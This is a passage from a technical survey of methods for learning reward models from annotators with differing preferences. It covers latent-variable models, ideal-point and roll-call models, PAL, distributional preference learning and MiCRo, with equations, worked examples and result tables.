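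Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units, which are the entries of the latent vector whose mean varies noticeably between users. The table shows the percentage of active units on data with two types of user, for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| KL weight | VPL, 3B | SPL, 3B | VPL, 8B | SPL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 92% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 93% | 91% | 97% |
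| 0.00003 | 14% | 70% | 91% | 90% |

With four types, VPL had no active units at any of these settings, while 77% to 96% of SPL's units were active. SPL also predicted about 62% of choices correctly there, compared with 57% for VPL.

The share of active units can reveal a total collapse, but a latent vector may vary between users without being useful. On the two-type data, the 3-billion-parameter VPL scored 62.4% with 88% of its units active and 62.0% with none active. When Kim and Kim gave the models only two to four comparisons per user on the four-type data, VPL did no better than a single reward, even though 31% of its units were active. SPL led by only about one percentage point in that test, so it also performs poorly with very few choices.

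The swap loss seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. On the 8-billion-parameter model with four types, adding only this loss to VPL left accuracy at 57% with no active units. Removing it from the full method lowered accuracy only from 62.2% to 62.1%, though accuracy fell three points on the smaller model. The extra transformations appear to account for much of the improvement.

The idea of an exactly opposite user also conflicts with the fact that most people share some preferences, such as liking correct answers better than wrong ones. If reversing $z$ always reversed a person's preferences, a user at $z=0$, the centre of the prior, would be indifferent between all answers. SPL gives the swap loss a tiny weight and applies it only to the encoder, so the decoder can still learn shared preferences.

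### Learning from demonstrations in the prompt

Transformers, the networks behind language models, can often learn a task from examples in their input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses this ability to infer a new user's reward. The model receives some of the user's comparisons and choices, then a new comparison, and predicts which option the user will choose. It needs no separate encoder, prior or KL penalty.

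Their theory assumes that rewards are linear in known features, as in the analysis of pooled fitting. Let $X_j$ be the feature difference in comparison $j$, and let $c_j$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the choice. A simplified one-layer transformer predicts the choice on a new pair with difference $X$ as

$$\sigma\Big(X^\top A\,\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M c_j X_j\Big),$$

where $A$ is a trained matrix. The correct probability is $\sigma(X^\top w)$. The model therefore estimates the taste vector $w$ by multiplying an average of the user's choices by a fixed matrix.

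This estimate has a bias that more demonstrations cannot remove. If a single feature's difference is always 1 or −1, then with unlimited data the average becomes $\tanh(w/2)$, which is 0.46 for $w=1$, 0.76 for $w=2$ and 0.96 for $w=4$. A multiplier of 2.16 gives the right estimate for a user with $w=1$, but it gives 1.65 for $w=2$ and 2.09 for $w=4$. No single multiplier works for everyone, because the average levels off as preferences become stronger.

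Sun, Xu and Wei prove that a simplified transformer cannot adapt to unseen users from binary choices alone, but they conclude more broadly that this is "fundamentally impossible" even with an expressive transformer. The average in the example still determines $w$ exactly, since $\tanh$ can be inverted, and a logistic regression on the new user's choices would also find the right value if the features vary enough. The simplified transformer fails because it uses a fixed linear step to turn the average into an estimate.

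Their solution also uses response times. They assume that a person accumulates noisy evidence at a rate set by the reward gap and chooses once the evidence reaches a threshold, so close decisions take longer. Under this model, the average of $c$ divided by the average response time is exactly twice the reward gap, so the linear step works for users with any taste.

In a simulation, the researchers trained GPT-2 on users from two groups and tested it on a third. Accuracy on the new group was 69% without response times and 88% with them. They also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on unseen people rose from 63% to 71%. This is rare evidence from real people, but the features included each person's own ratings of the foods, so the model had to infer only how people combined their ratings.

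Response times would be harder to use for chatbot answers, because annotators spend much of that time reading. The theory also averages choices and times over many people with identical tastes who judge the same pair, so a developer would have to know which annotators share a taste before learning what that taste is.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) assumes that all the demonstrations reflect one criterion. Its model outputs a distribution over the probability that one answer beats another. Like VPL, it can express uncertainty, but about a particular comparison rather than a person's taste as a whole.

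### Preference directions without annotator identities

VPL needs data that shows which choices came from the same annotator. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) proposes P3L, which can learn from anonymous data. P3L represents each robot movement as a list of numbers and, in every comparison, subtracts the rejected movement's list from the preferred movement's. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite as candidate tastes.

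To place a new user, P3L collects some comparisons from them and checks how well each direction $v_k$ predicts their choices. With $d_j$ as the winner-minus-loser difference in comparison $j$, the weight of direction $k$ is

$$a_k \propto \exp\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \log\sigma(v_k^\top d_j)\Big),$$

and the user's taste vector is the weighted sum of the directions. This resembles a responsibility, but uses the average log-probability where Bayes' rule would use the total. More comparisons therefore make the weights more accurate without concentrating them on the best direction. Placement needs no retraining and works with any number of comparisons.

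P3L can do without identities because its directions contain very little information about disagreement. PCA works from the covariance matrix

$$\mathbb{E}[dd^\top] - \mathbb{E}[d]\,\mathbb{E}[d]^\top.$$

Swapping a winner and loser changes $d$ to $-d$ and leaves $dd^\top$ the same, so the choices affect only the second term, through their average. The directions mostly describe how the movements themselves differ. P3L thus assumes that the largest differences between movements are also the ones people care about. It also assumes linear rewards and requires developers to set the number of directions in advance.

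Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated control tasks in which each user cared about one objective. The table shows results for a kitchen robot with four possible tasks. The methods received up to 180 comparisons to identify a new user's preference. One version of P3L used annotator identities to train its representation of the movements.

| Method | Uses identities | Choices predicted correctly | Task success |
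|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | No | 55% | 0% |
| VPL | Yes | 52% | 10% |
| P3L | Yes | 78% | 66% |
| P3L | No | 72% | 5% |

Without annotator identities, P3L predicted choices almost as well as with them, but its policies rarely completed the task. In a simpler reaching task, P3L did well on both measures without identities.

VPL's poor results are weaker evidence about latent vectors in general. Kalra and colleagues attribute some of its failures to posterior collapse, but they describe an encoder that produced invalid numbers during training. That is a numerical failure, whereas in posterior collapse the decoder learns to ignore a working encoder. They also object that VPL needs a fixed number of comparisons, which was true of the version they tested but not of the language version, which has a self-attention layer.

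## People and answers as points in one space

The latent vectors in VPL have no fixed meaning, because the decoder can turn them into rewards in whatever way fits the choices. In spatial models, a person's vector gives the coordinates of their ideal point, and answers closer to that point get higher rewards. Psychologists devised these models for rankings, and political scientists have long used them to estimate legislators' positions from their votes.

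### Unfolding a set of rankings

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model in 1950. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, explains that Coombs distrusted the strong numerical assumptions behind other ways of measuring attitudes and wanted to rely only on how people ranked things.

Suppose candidates for office differ only in how far left or right they are. A voter at the left end ranks them from left to right, a voter at the right end ranks them from right to left, and a voter in the middle prefers the central candidates. No voter can rank a central candidate last, since no point on the line is closer to both ends than to the middle. With four candidates, a given line allows only 7 of the 24 possible rankings. Coombs's unfolding technique infers the line from people's rankings, without needing to know the candidates' order beforehand.

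Rankings also carry some information about distances. If summaries A, B, C and D run from shortest to longest, someone who ranks them B, C, D, A is closer to B than to C, so their ideal length is below the midpoint between B and C. They are also closer to D than to A, so their ideal is above the midpoint between A and D. Both can be true only if C and D are closer together than A and B. However, a single ranking fits many different lines, as Hettmansperger and Thomas (2025) note in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding*, so the method needs people with varied ideals.

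### What a map of legislators shows

Coombs's basic model has no randomness, but real votes rarely fit a line perfectly. In the 1980s Poole and Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, which estimates legislators' ideal points from recorded votes, known as roll calls, and allows for noise. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) uses a similar model. Each roll call has a "yea" position and a "nay" position. A legislator's utility for each position is minus its squared distance from their ideal point, plus normally distributed noise. The legislator votes for the position with the higher utility.

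In one dimension, the fitted map puts legislators on a line and gives each roll call a cutpoint halfway between its yea and nay positions. Legislators on one side of the cutpoint will probably vote yea and those on the other side nay. Clinton and colleagues fitted such a map to 444,326 votes in the US House of Representatives between 1999 and 2001. With only one number per member, the model classified 89.9% of the votes correctly, though some came from lopsided roll calls, which are easy to predict. In a map of the Senate for the same period, Susan Collins had a 98% probability of being the median senator.

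These maps show how legislators vote, which may differ from what they privately want. Clinton and colleagues warn that if parties pressure their members to vote together, the map will show the parties as farther apart than their members' preferences are. Annotators who follow the same vendor's instructions could likewise appear close together despite having different tastes.

### The algebra of squared distance

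Let $x$ and $y$ now stand for the positions of two answers and $a$ for a person's ideal point. If the reward is minus the squared distance, then

$$r_a(x) = -\|x-a\|^2 = 2a\cdot x - \|x\|^2 - \|a\|^2.$$

The term $\|a\|^2$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the person compares two of them:

$$r_a(x) - r_a(y) = 2a\cdot(x-y) - \big(\|x\|^2-\|y\|^2\big).$$

This gap is linear in $a$, so the squared-distance model is a linear model of individual taste plus one shared reward. The first part of the gap is the individual reward, with taste vector $2a$, and the second part is the shared reward, which favours answers near the origin.

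In the running example, the detailed answer sits at 1 on a line and the short one at −1. For a person whose ideal point is $a$, the reward gap between the two answers is $4a$, so type A annotators, with a gap of 2, have their ideal point at 0.5, and type B annotators have theirs at −0.5. The table adds a medium answer at 0 and a person who only slightly prefers detail to brevity, with a gap of 0.5.

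| Annotator | Ideal point | Reward of short | Reward of medium | Reward of detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.5 | −2.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Slightly prefers detail | 0.125 | −1.27 | −0.02 | −0.77 |
| Type B | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −2.25 |

A linear model with length as its only feature would put the medium answer's reward halfway between the other two for everyone. The shared term raises the medium answer's reward by 1, so the person who slightly prefers detail likes that answer best and nobody can like it least.

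The population's average reward equals the reward of someone at the average ideal point, plus a constant. With 70% type A and 30% type B, that point is 0.2, so the medium answer has the highest average reward of the three.

The same formula appears in educational testing as the two-parameter item response model. In its logistic form, a student with ability $a$ answers question $j$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\beta_j\cdot a - \alpha_j)$, where $\beta_j$ measures how well the question separates strong from weak students and $\alpha_j$ measures its difficulty. A comparison of two answers is such a question, with

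$$\beta = 2(x-y), \qquad \alpha = \|x\|^2-\|y\|^2.$$

Two nearly identical answers have a $\beta$ close to zero, so a choice between them reveals little about the person. Clinton and colleagues assume normal noise, which gives a slightly different curve from $\sigma$. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses Gumbel noise instead, which gives the logistic form. Political scientists can estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each roll call because many legislators vote on it, whereas a reward model has to estimate the positions of chatbot answers from their text.

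### When the choice of distance matters

Plain distance and squared distance give each person the same ranking of answers, but different choice probabilities. Under squared distance, a person at 5 has a gap of 20 between the answers at 1 and −1, and a person at 50 has a gap of 200. Under plain distance, both have a gap of 2. NOMINATE uses a bell-shaped utility curve that flattens out far from the ideal point, so legislators far from both positions are almost indifferent between them. Neither plain distance nor the bell-shaped curve gives a gap that is linear in $a$. The difference may matter little in practice, since for the House data, Clinton and colleagues' ideal points had a correlation of 0.996 with those from a version of NOMINATE.

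City-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, can rank answers differently from straight-line distance. Suppose a person's ideal point is the origin, one answer is at (2, 2) and another is at (3, 0). The straight-line distances are 2.83 and 3, so the person prefers the answer at (2, 2). The city-block distances are 4 and 3, which reverses the preference. Here, straight-line distance treats one large fault as worse than two moderate ones. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) cites several works that favour city-block distance and one analysis suggesting that straight-line distance doesn't fit real voting data.

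People may also care more about some directions than others. Coombs and the demographer Lolagene Coombs studied how many boys and girls people in several countries wanted. Ideal points for the total number of children and the balance between the sexes described these wishes better than ideal points for the numbers of boys and girls. The two descriptions would be equivalent under ordinary distance, because their axes differ only by a 45° rotation. The finding therefore suggests that people weigh the total and the balance differently.

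A matrix $M$ can represent such weights by changing the squared distance to $(x-a)^\top M(x-a)$. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, estimate $M$ and one person's ideal point together. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, extend this to many people who share the same $M$. The gap is then

$$2a^\top M(x-y) - \big(x^\top Mx - y^\top My\big),$$

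which is still a personal linear part plus a shared part. If every person had a different $M$, the second part would differ between people too, and the model would no longer reduce to a linear taste plus a shared reward.

Each person needs to provide much less data when people share $M$. With $d$ features, $M$ has $d(d+1)/2$ free numbers and each ideal point has $d$. For 100 features, one person alone would need to provide at least 5,150 measurements, but 1,000 people who share $M$ need only about 105 each. These counts assume that the gaps are measured exactly. Canal and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed grows with $d$ in a similar way when choices are noisy.

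They also tested the method on 48 people's choices among 37 colours, which they described by lightness and two measures of hue. A learned $M$ shared by everyone predicted choices much better than ordinary distance did, and the result depended mostly on lightness. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, the shared $M$ did slightly better than a separate one for each person. The separate ones did better with more data, so these people may have differed in their weights as well as their ideals.

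### Fixing the map in place

Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole map leaves every distance unchanged, so people's choices can't determine the directions of its axes. Analysts therefore have to decide what each axis means. The map's scale is also arbitrary, as with ordinary rewards, because more noise can offset larger distances.

Political scientists fix the coordinates of such a space with anchor legislators. In one dimension, they can fix the positions of two senators, such as the liberal Ted Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. In $d$ dimensions, they need $d+1$ anchors. Setting the average position to zero and the spread to one also works in one dimension, but leaves left and right interchangeable. In *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences*, Lofland, Rodríguez and Moser (2016) note that the choice of anchors doesn't affect the results as long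 as the anchors are far apart and on opposite sides.

Comparing positions across two maps is harder. In 2001 Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Clinton and colleagues fitted separate maps to the votes before and after the switch and gave both the same average and spread. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, seemed to move from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st. Lofland and colleagues object that matching the averages and spreads does not guarantee a common scale. Their own model identifies senators whose positions did not change and uses them as bridges between the maps. With it, they found no evidence that the change of majority had affected senators' positions.

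Annotators are not publicly known for preferring short or detailed answers, but developers could create anchors. They could ask one person to favour short answers and another to favour detailed ones, then fix these two at −1 and +1 on a one-dimensional map. Annotators who worked on two datasets could link them if their tastes stayed the same. Such anchors would not improve predictions, but they would make people's coordinates easier to interpret and compare.

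### PAL: ideal points as mixtures of prototypes

Canal and colleagues' method still needs about as many comparisons per person as there are features, and language models often represent a text with thousands of features. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of comparisons needed by restricting where ideal points can lie. In the first version, PAL-A, a language model turns a prompt $q$ and an answer $x$ into lists of numbers. A learned map $f$, typically a small two-layer network, then places the pair in a new space where ordinary distance should reflect how people judge similarity. All users share this map.

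They also share $K$ learned prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$, which act as typical ideal points. User $i$ has an ideal point that is a weighted average of the prototypes:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^K w_{ik}\,p_k, \qquad w_{ik}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_{ik}=1.$$

With the sign chosen so that higher is better, the reward is

$$r_i(q,x) = -\big\|f(x;q)-f(a_i)\big\|^2.$$

PAL-A gives a user the same ideal point for every prompt. PAL-B lets the ideal depend on the prompt, since someone may want a short answer about the weather but a long one about a medical diagnosis. Each prototype is now a function $g_k$ that turns the prompt into a direction, and the reward is

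$$r_i(q,x) = f(x)\cdot \sum_{k=1}^K w_{ik}\,g_k(q).$$

Here $f(x)$ always has length one, so the term $\|f(x)\|^2$ is the same for all answers and cancels. Ranking answers by this reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by distance. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A can be harder to train well.

In PAL-B, and in PAL-A with a linear map, a user's reward gap is the weighted average of the gaps of the $K$ prototypes. In the running example, if two prototypes have gaps of 2 and −2, weights of 0.625 and 0.375 give the person's gap of 0.5. These weights, unlike a mixture model's responsibilities, describe the taste itself, and more data makes them more accurate without pushing them toward 0 or 1.

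The weights have to be interpreted alongside the prototypes' positions. If the prototypes moved outward to gaps of 4 and −4, the same person would have weights of 0.5625 and 0.4375. PAL also can't represent anyone outside the region that the prototypes span. With gaps of 2 and −2, the closest match for a person with a gap of 3 is the first prototype. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future versions keep learning prototypes as new users arrive.

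Training adjusts the map, the prototypes and everyone's weights together by gradient descent, so the data must record who made each choice. To place a new user, PAL freezes the map and prototypes and fits only the $K$ weights, which amount to one free number when there are two prototypes. Before the user makes any choices, PAL can start from the average of existing users. In a test on Reddit summaries with preferences based on length, PAL needed 20 comparisons to predict new users' choices about as accurately as those of existing users.

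*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) re-implements PAL with a dot product between the answer's features and the user's ideal point, instead of a distance. Unless the features have a fixed length, this removes the shared term, and the "ideal point" becomes a direction, with answers scoring higher the further they lie along it.

### How many comparisons PAL needs

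Chen and colleagues' theory covers PAL-A with a linear map. It assumes that there are fewer prototypes than users or features, that the parameters and the loss are bounded, and that a small change in the predicted gap can't change the loss abruptly. Each comparison involves two items drawn independently and uniformly from a sphere. Suppose that $N$ users make $m$ comparisons each and that items have $D$ features. With high probability, the expected loss on new pairs exceeds that of the best possible model of this kind by at most about

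$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+KD+KN}{Nm}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The three terms in the numerator correspond to the shared map, the prototypes and the users' weights. Once $N$ is at least of the order of $D^2$, the bound becomes $\sqrt{K/m}$. The number of comparisons per person then grows with the number of prototypes instead of the number of features.

For a new user who makes $m$ comparisons, the bound is about

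$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}.$$

The first term comes from errors in the map and prototypes, so the new user's choices can't reduce it. With 1,000 features, $D^2$ is a million, so a small bound requires more than a million training users. This is only an upper bound, so PAL may work with far fewer people. But the proof does not cover PAL-B or the nonlinear networks in the experiments, and two answers to the same prompt are usually more alike than two random points on a sphere. The bound also compares PAL with the best model that has $K$ prototypes, which may predict poorly if people's tastes don't fit that structure.

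### Qualities without an ideal amount

Some qualities have no ideal amount. Tversky points out that people generally want more money and less pain, but tend to prefer intermediate levels of temperature or risk. Accuracy in a chatbot's answers seems more like money, so it makes little sense to set an ideal point beyond which an answer is too accurate.

A preference for an ideal point can still look like a desire for more if the point is far enough away. In *Spherical Preferences*, Chambers and Echenique (2019) study preferences in three or more dimensions where adding the same change to two options doesn't affect their ranking if the change is at right angles to both. They prove that a person whose preferences are also continuous, complete and transitive wants to go as far as possible in one direction, as close as possible to an ideal point, or as far as possible from a worst point. A preference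 for one direction is the limit of ideal-point preferences as the ideal point moves farther away and the spheres around it become larger.

In the running example, suppose the detailed and short answers are at 0.1 and −0.1, and the two types' ideal points are at 5 and −5. The gaps are still 2 and −2, but the medium answer's bonus falls from 1 to 0.01, so the model is almost linear. A desire that everyone shares is also easy to include, because adding a linear reward $c\cdot x$ for everyone moves every ideal point by $c/2$.

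Two parts of PAL's design help answer this objection, though Chen and colleagues do not present them that way. PAL-A's learned map can place the most accurate answers near everyone's ideal point, whatever their original features. In PAL-B, the reward rises as the angle between the answer and the user's preferred direction shrinks, so extra length in the original features need not count as overshooting. But the reward is still bounded, and it still has a best direction for each prompt.

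Coombs had a different defence, that "good things satiate" while "bad things escalate". Each added detail helps a reader less, while the added reading time becomes more of a burden, so some intermediate amount is best. This explains an ideal length better than an ideal level of accuracy, because greater accuracy need not burden the reader. The choice between a linear and an ideal-point reward matters most when a trained policy produces answers outside the range of the comparisons. A linear reward for detail would keep rising as the answers grew longer, while an ideal-point reward would eventually fall. An ideal-point reward for accuracy would also eventually fall, wrongly penalising more accurate answers.

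## Differing criteria rather than differing people

Types, latent vectors and ideal points describe an annotator, and most models keep them fixed across comparisons. But the same annotator may judge a medical answer by its accuracy and a poem by its originality. Pooled data would then contain several reward functions even if all annotators were alike. On this view, much of the mixture comes from annotators using different criteria for different comparisons, and one annotator can belong to several components.

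### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat differing people and differing criteria as two cases of one problem. They write the reward as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is what the reward model sees and $z$ is the hidden context, meaning anything else that affects the choice. The hidden context can be the annotator's identity, the criterion, a lapse of judgment or the day of the week. A pooled reward model aggregates over all of these by Borda count.

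Their case study uses Anthropic's preference data. In half of the comparisons, annotators picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer.

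| Criterion in training data | Harmful answer ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was almost as accurate on helpfulness as the first model, but it preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. This can happen even when annotators agree about values, because a harmful answer that does what the user asked can score well on helpfulness, and that score can offset the harm in the pooled reward.

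If the data record the criterion, developers can train two reward models and decide how to combine them. If not, distributional preference learning (DPL), the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, can at least detect the problem. One version outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a variance $s^2(a)$ for each answer's reward. The share of the variation in rewards that the text explains is then

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s^2(a)]}.$$

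Distributional preference learning (DPL) estimates a distribution of rewards for each answer. The share of reward variance explained by differences between answers was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. Developers can also rank answers by the 1st percentile of each reward distribution, which penalises answers that are excellent by one criterion and terrible by another. In another version of DPL, ranking this way cut the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But DPL estimates a separate spread for each answer, so it can't distinguish two criteria from two types of people.

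### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreements between annotators in two datasets of answer pairs. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers called a pair contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Three of the researchers then examined 50 contested pairs from each dataset to find the causes of disagreement, and a pair could have more than one.

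| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

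With so few pairs, the larger shares could easily be off by 10 percentage points. Still, style clearly accounts for much of the disagreement, and mistakes in the answers account for much less.

These disagreements mostly don't show up in the scores of ordinary reward models. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, scored the two answers nearly as far apart on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, with average reward gaps of 1.22 and 1.57. The gap was 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

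A small reward gap is also a poor sign that annotators disagree about a pair. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a strongly contested pair had a smaller gap than a pair that was not strongly contested. Guessing would give 50%. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%, even when trained on every annotator's label rather than the majority label. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards did somewhat better, at 55% to 65%.

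Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to personal preferences, but their study compares different people on the same pair, so it doesn't show whether these differences persist. Someone who prefers a short answer may always like brevity, or may have imagined a reader in a hurry. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model introduces itself as a server, while the other answer displays a command prompt. Which one an annotator prefers depends on how they understood the request, and may reveal little about what they like on other prompts.

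Repeated judgments show that one person's standard can shift. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where an annotator scored the same answer to the same prompt twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In one case, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the annotator saw it as balanced one time and evasive the other. They attributed 32% of the cases to such competing standards and 57% to annotators having no real preference, but they inferred these causes from the content, without asking the annotators.

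### How MiCRo works

MiCRo, the method of Shen and colleagues, gives every comparison its own hidden component. A frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. On top of it sit $K$ linear layers, called heads, each of which outputs a reward $r_k$. A small network called the router takes the prompt and outputs mixing weights $f_k(x)$ that sum to one. The first stage of training minimises

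$$-\frac1N\sum_n \log \sum_k f_k(x_n)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x_n,y_n^w)-r_k(x_n,y_n^l)\big) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_n\sum_k f_k(x_n)\log f_k(x_n).$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the mixture. Suppose two heads have equal weights, and for one comparison the first gives the observed choice a probability of 90% and the second gives it 20%. The first head's responsibility for this comparison is then $0.45/(0.45+0.10) \approx 0.82$, so the comparison mainly trains that head. Heads that start slightly different therefore specialise, much as types do in EM. But when the same annotator judges another pair, the calculation starts again from the router's weights.

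The second term pulls the weights for each prompt toward equality, so that no head dominates. With $\alpha = 0.5$, as in the experiments, moving from equal weights to 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.18 to the loss. The move is worthwhile in the example because it raises the log-probability of the choice by 0.41. If the heads had assigned the choice probabilities of 60% and 50%, the gain would be only 0.07, and more even weights would give a lower loss.

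A prompt often doesn't reveal what the user wants. The second stage therefore adds a sentence of context to the prompt, such as a request for clear, easy instructions. It freezes the heads and retrains only the router, using about 50 comparisons with context for each attribute. For each comparison, a procedure called Hedge computes target weights

$$\omega_k \;\propto\; f_k(x,c)\; p_k^{1/\tau},$$

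where $c$ is the context and $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ gave to the observed choice. The router then learns to predict these targets from the prompt and context.

At $\tau = 1$ the targets would be the ordinary responsibilities. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or lower, which raises $p_k$ to at least the 1,000th power. The head that best predicted the choice then gets almost all the weight, unless the router had given it almost none. After training, a new user only has to describe what they want, and MiCRo combines the heads' predictions accordingly. The criterion is no longer hidden, since the user has stated it.

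### What MiCRo's components represent

Shen and colleagues built their main training data from answers rated on several attributes. For each attribute, they marked the higher-rated answer as the winner and left out ties. They also removed pairs on which every attribute favoured the same answer, then mixed the rest without recording which attribute had decided each one. The data contained no annotator identities, so any hidden structure MiCRo found probably reflected differing criteria.

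The table shows how often three of the ten heads trained on the RPR dataset picked the answer that was better on each attribute. A figure below 50% means the head usually picked the worse answer.

| Attribute | Head 4 | Head 8 | Head 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 100% | 28% | 92% |
| Scientific rigour | 95% | 21% | 89% |
| Factual accuracy | 96% | 31% | 87% |
| Creativity | 33% | 90% | 46% |
| Linguistic creativity | 28% | 95% | 65% |
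| Humour | 35% | 95% | 94% |

Three heads roughly followed head 4's pattern and six followed head 8's, so the ten heads mostly captured one contrast between accuracy and creativity. On HelpSteer2, three of the five heads did best on helpfulness and correctness, and the other two on complexity and verbosity. MiCRo can therefore separate criteria that researchers have deliberately mixed, but these results do not show whether ordinary preference data contain such a mixture.

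Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained the same architecture on Reddit discussions from four broad topics, without topic labels. MiCRo's weights were almost exactly equal for every prompt. Only half of the prompts that most strongly activated a head came from that head's main topic, and the head was barely better than the others on that topic. The penalty that favours equal weights can't be the main reason they were so even, because they were almost as even in the same model without it.

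Wang and colleagues then reversed the penalty to favour concentrated weights for each prompt. They also added terms that kept all heads in use and discouraged similar rewards across heads. With these changes, 85% of a head's top prompts came from its main topic, though overall accuracy fell by about 2 points. On a larger dataset, heads specialised in tasks such as competition mathematics or summarising text.

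These components don't represent people, and they don't strictly represent criteria either, because a router that sees only the prompt can separate criteria only if they vary with the prompt. It may instead separate topics on which nobody disagrees.

### One hidden label per annotator or per comparison

The annotator-type likelihood draws one label $k$ per person, while the anonymous likelihood and MiCRo draw one per comparison. An intermediate model gives each person their own mixing weights $\theta$, then draws a label from those weights for every comparison:

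$$L = \prod_i \int \Big[\prod_j \sum_k \theta_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^w_{ij})-r_k(x_{ij},y^l_{ij})\big)\Big]\, p(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

This model reduces to annotator types if each annotator's $\theta$ puts all its weight on one component, and to the anonymous likelihood if all annotators have the same $\theta$. Between these extremes, one annotator may judge by brevity 10% of the time and another 50%.

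Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2014) introduced a model with this structure for fixed lists of items such as films in *A Topic Modeling Approach to Ranking*. The model's components are rankings instead of Bradley-Terry rewards, and a person's comparisons contradict each other only when the person switches rankings. They prove that the model is equivalent to a topic model, which treats a document as a mixture of topics and draws each word from one of them. The person corresponds to the document and each comparison to a word. *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also allows for noise within each ranking.

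Economists make the same distinction with continuous tastes. Standard mixed logit, following Revelt and Train, keeps each person's taste vector fixed. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, let it vary from one choice to the next:

$$w_{it} = \mu_i + \gamma_{it}, \qquad \mu_i \sim N(\zeta, \Sigma_B), \qquad \gamma_{it}\sim N(0,\Sigma_W).$$

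Here $\zeta$ is the population's average taste, $\Sigma_B$ measures how much people differ from one another, and $\Sigma_W$ measures how much one person's taste varies between choices. *Sparse Covariance Estimation in Logit Mixture Models* (Aboutaleb et al., 2020) notes that having several choices per person makes it possible to estimate both $\Sigma_B$ and $\Sigma_W$.

### Predicting a person's component on new prompts

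If components correspond to different people, an annotator's choices on some prompts should predict their component on others. In the running example, 70% of annotators prefer detail and 30% prefer brevity. Suppose instead that all annotators are alike, and each judges every comparison by detail with probability 70% and by brevity with probability 30%. The short answer wins 35% of the time in both cases, but a person's first choice helps predict their second only when annotators differ.

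| Source of the mixture | Short again after a short pick | Short after a detailed pick |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting types | 70% | 16% |
| Half use brevity 10% of the time, half 50% | 41% | 31% |
| New criterion for every comparison | 35% | 35% |

To run this test on real data, a developer could fit the components and divide each annotator's comparisons into two sets with different prompts. If the components reflect differences between annotators, an annotator's average responsibilities in the first set should improve predictions in the second. The baseline must account for the prompt. Otherwise, an annotator who received mostly poems might seem to have a lasting preference for originality.

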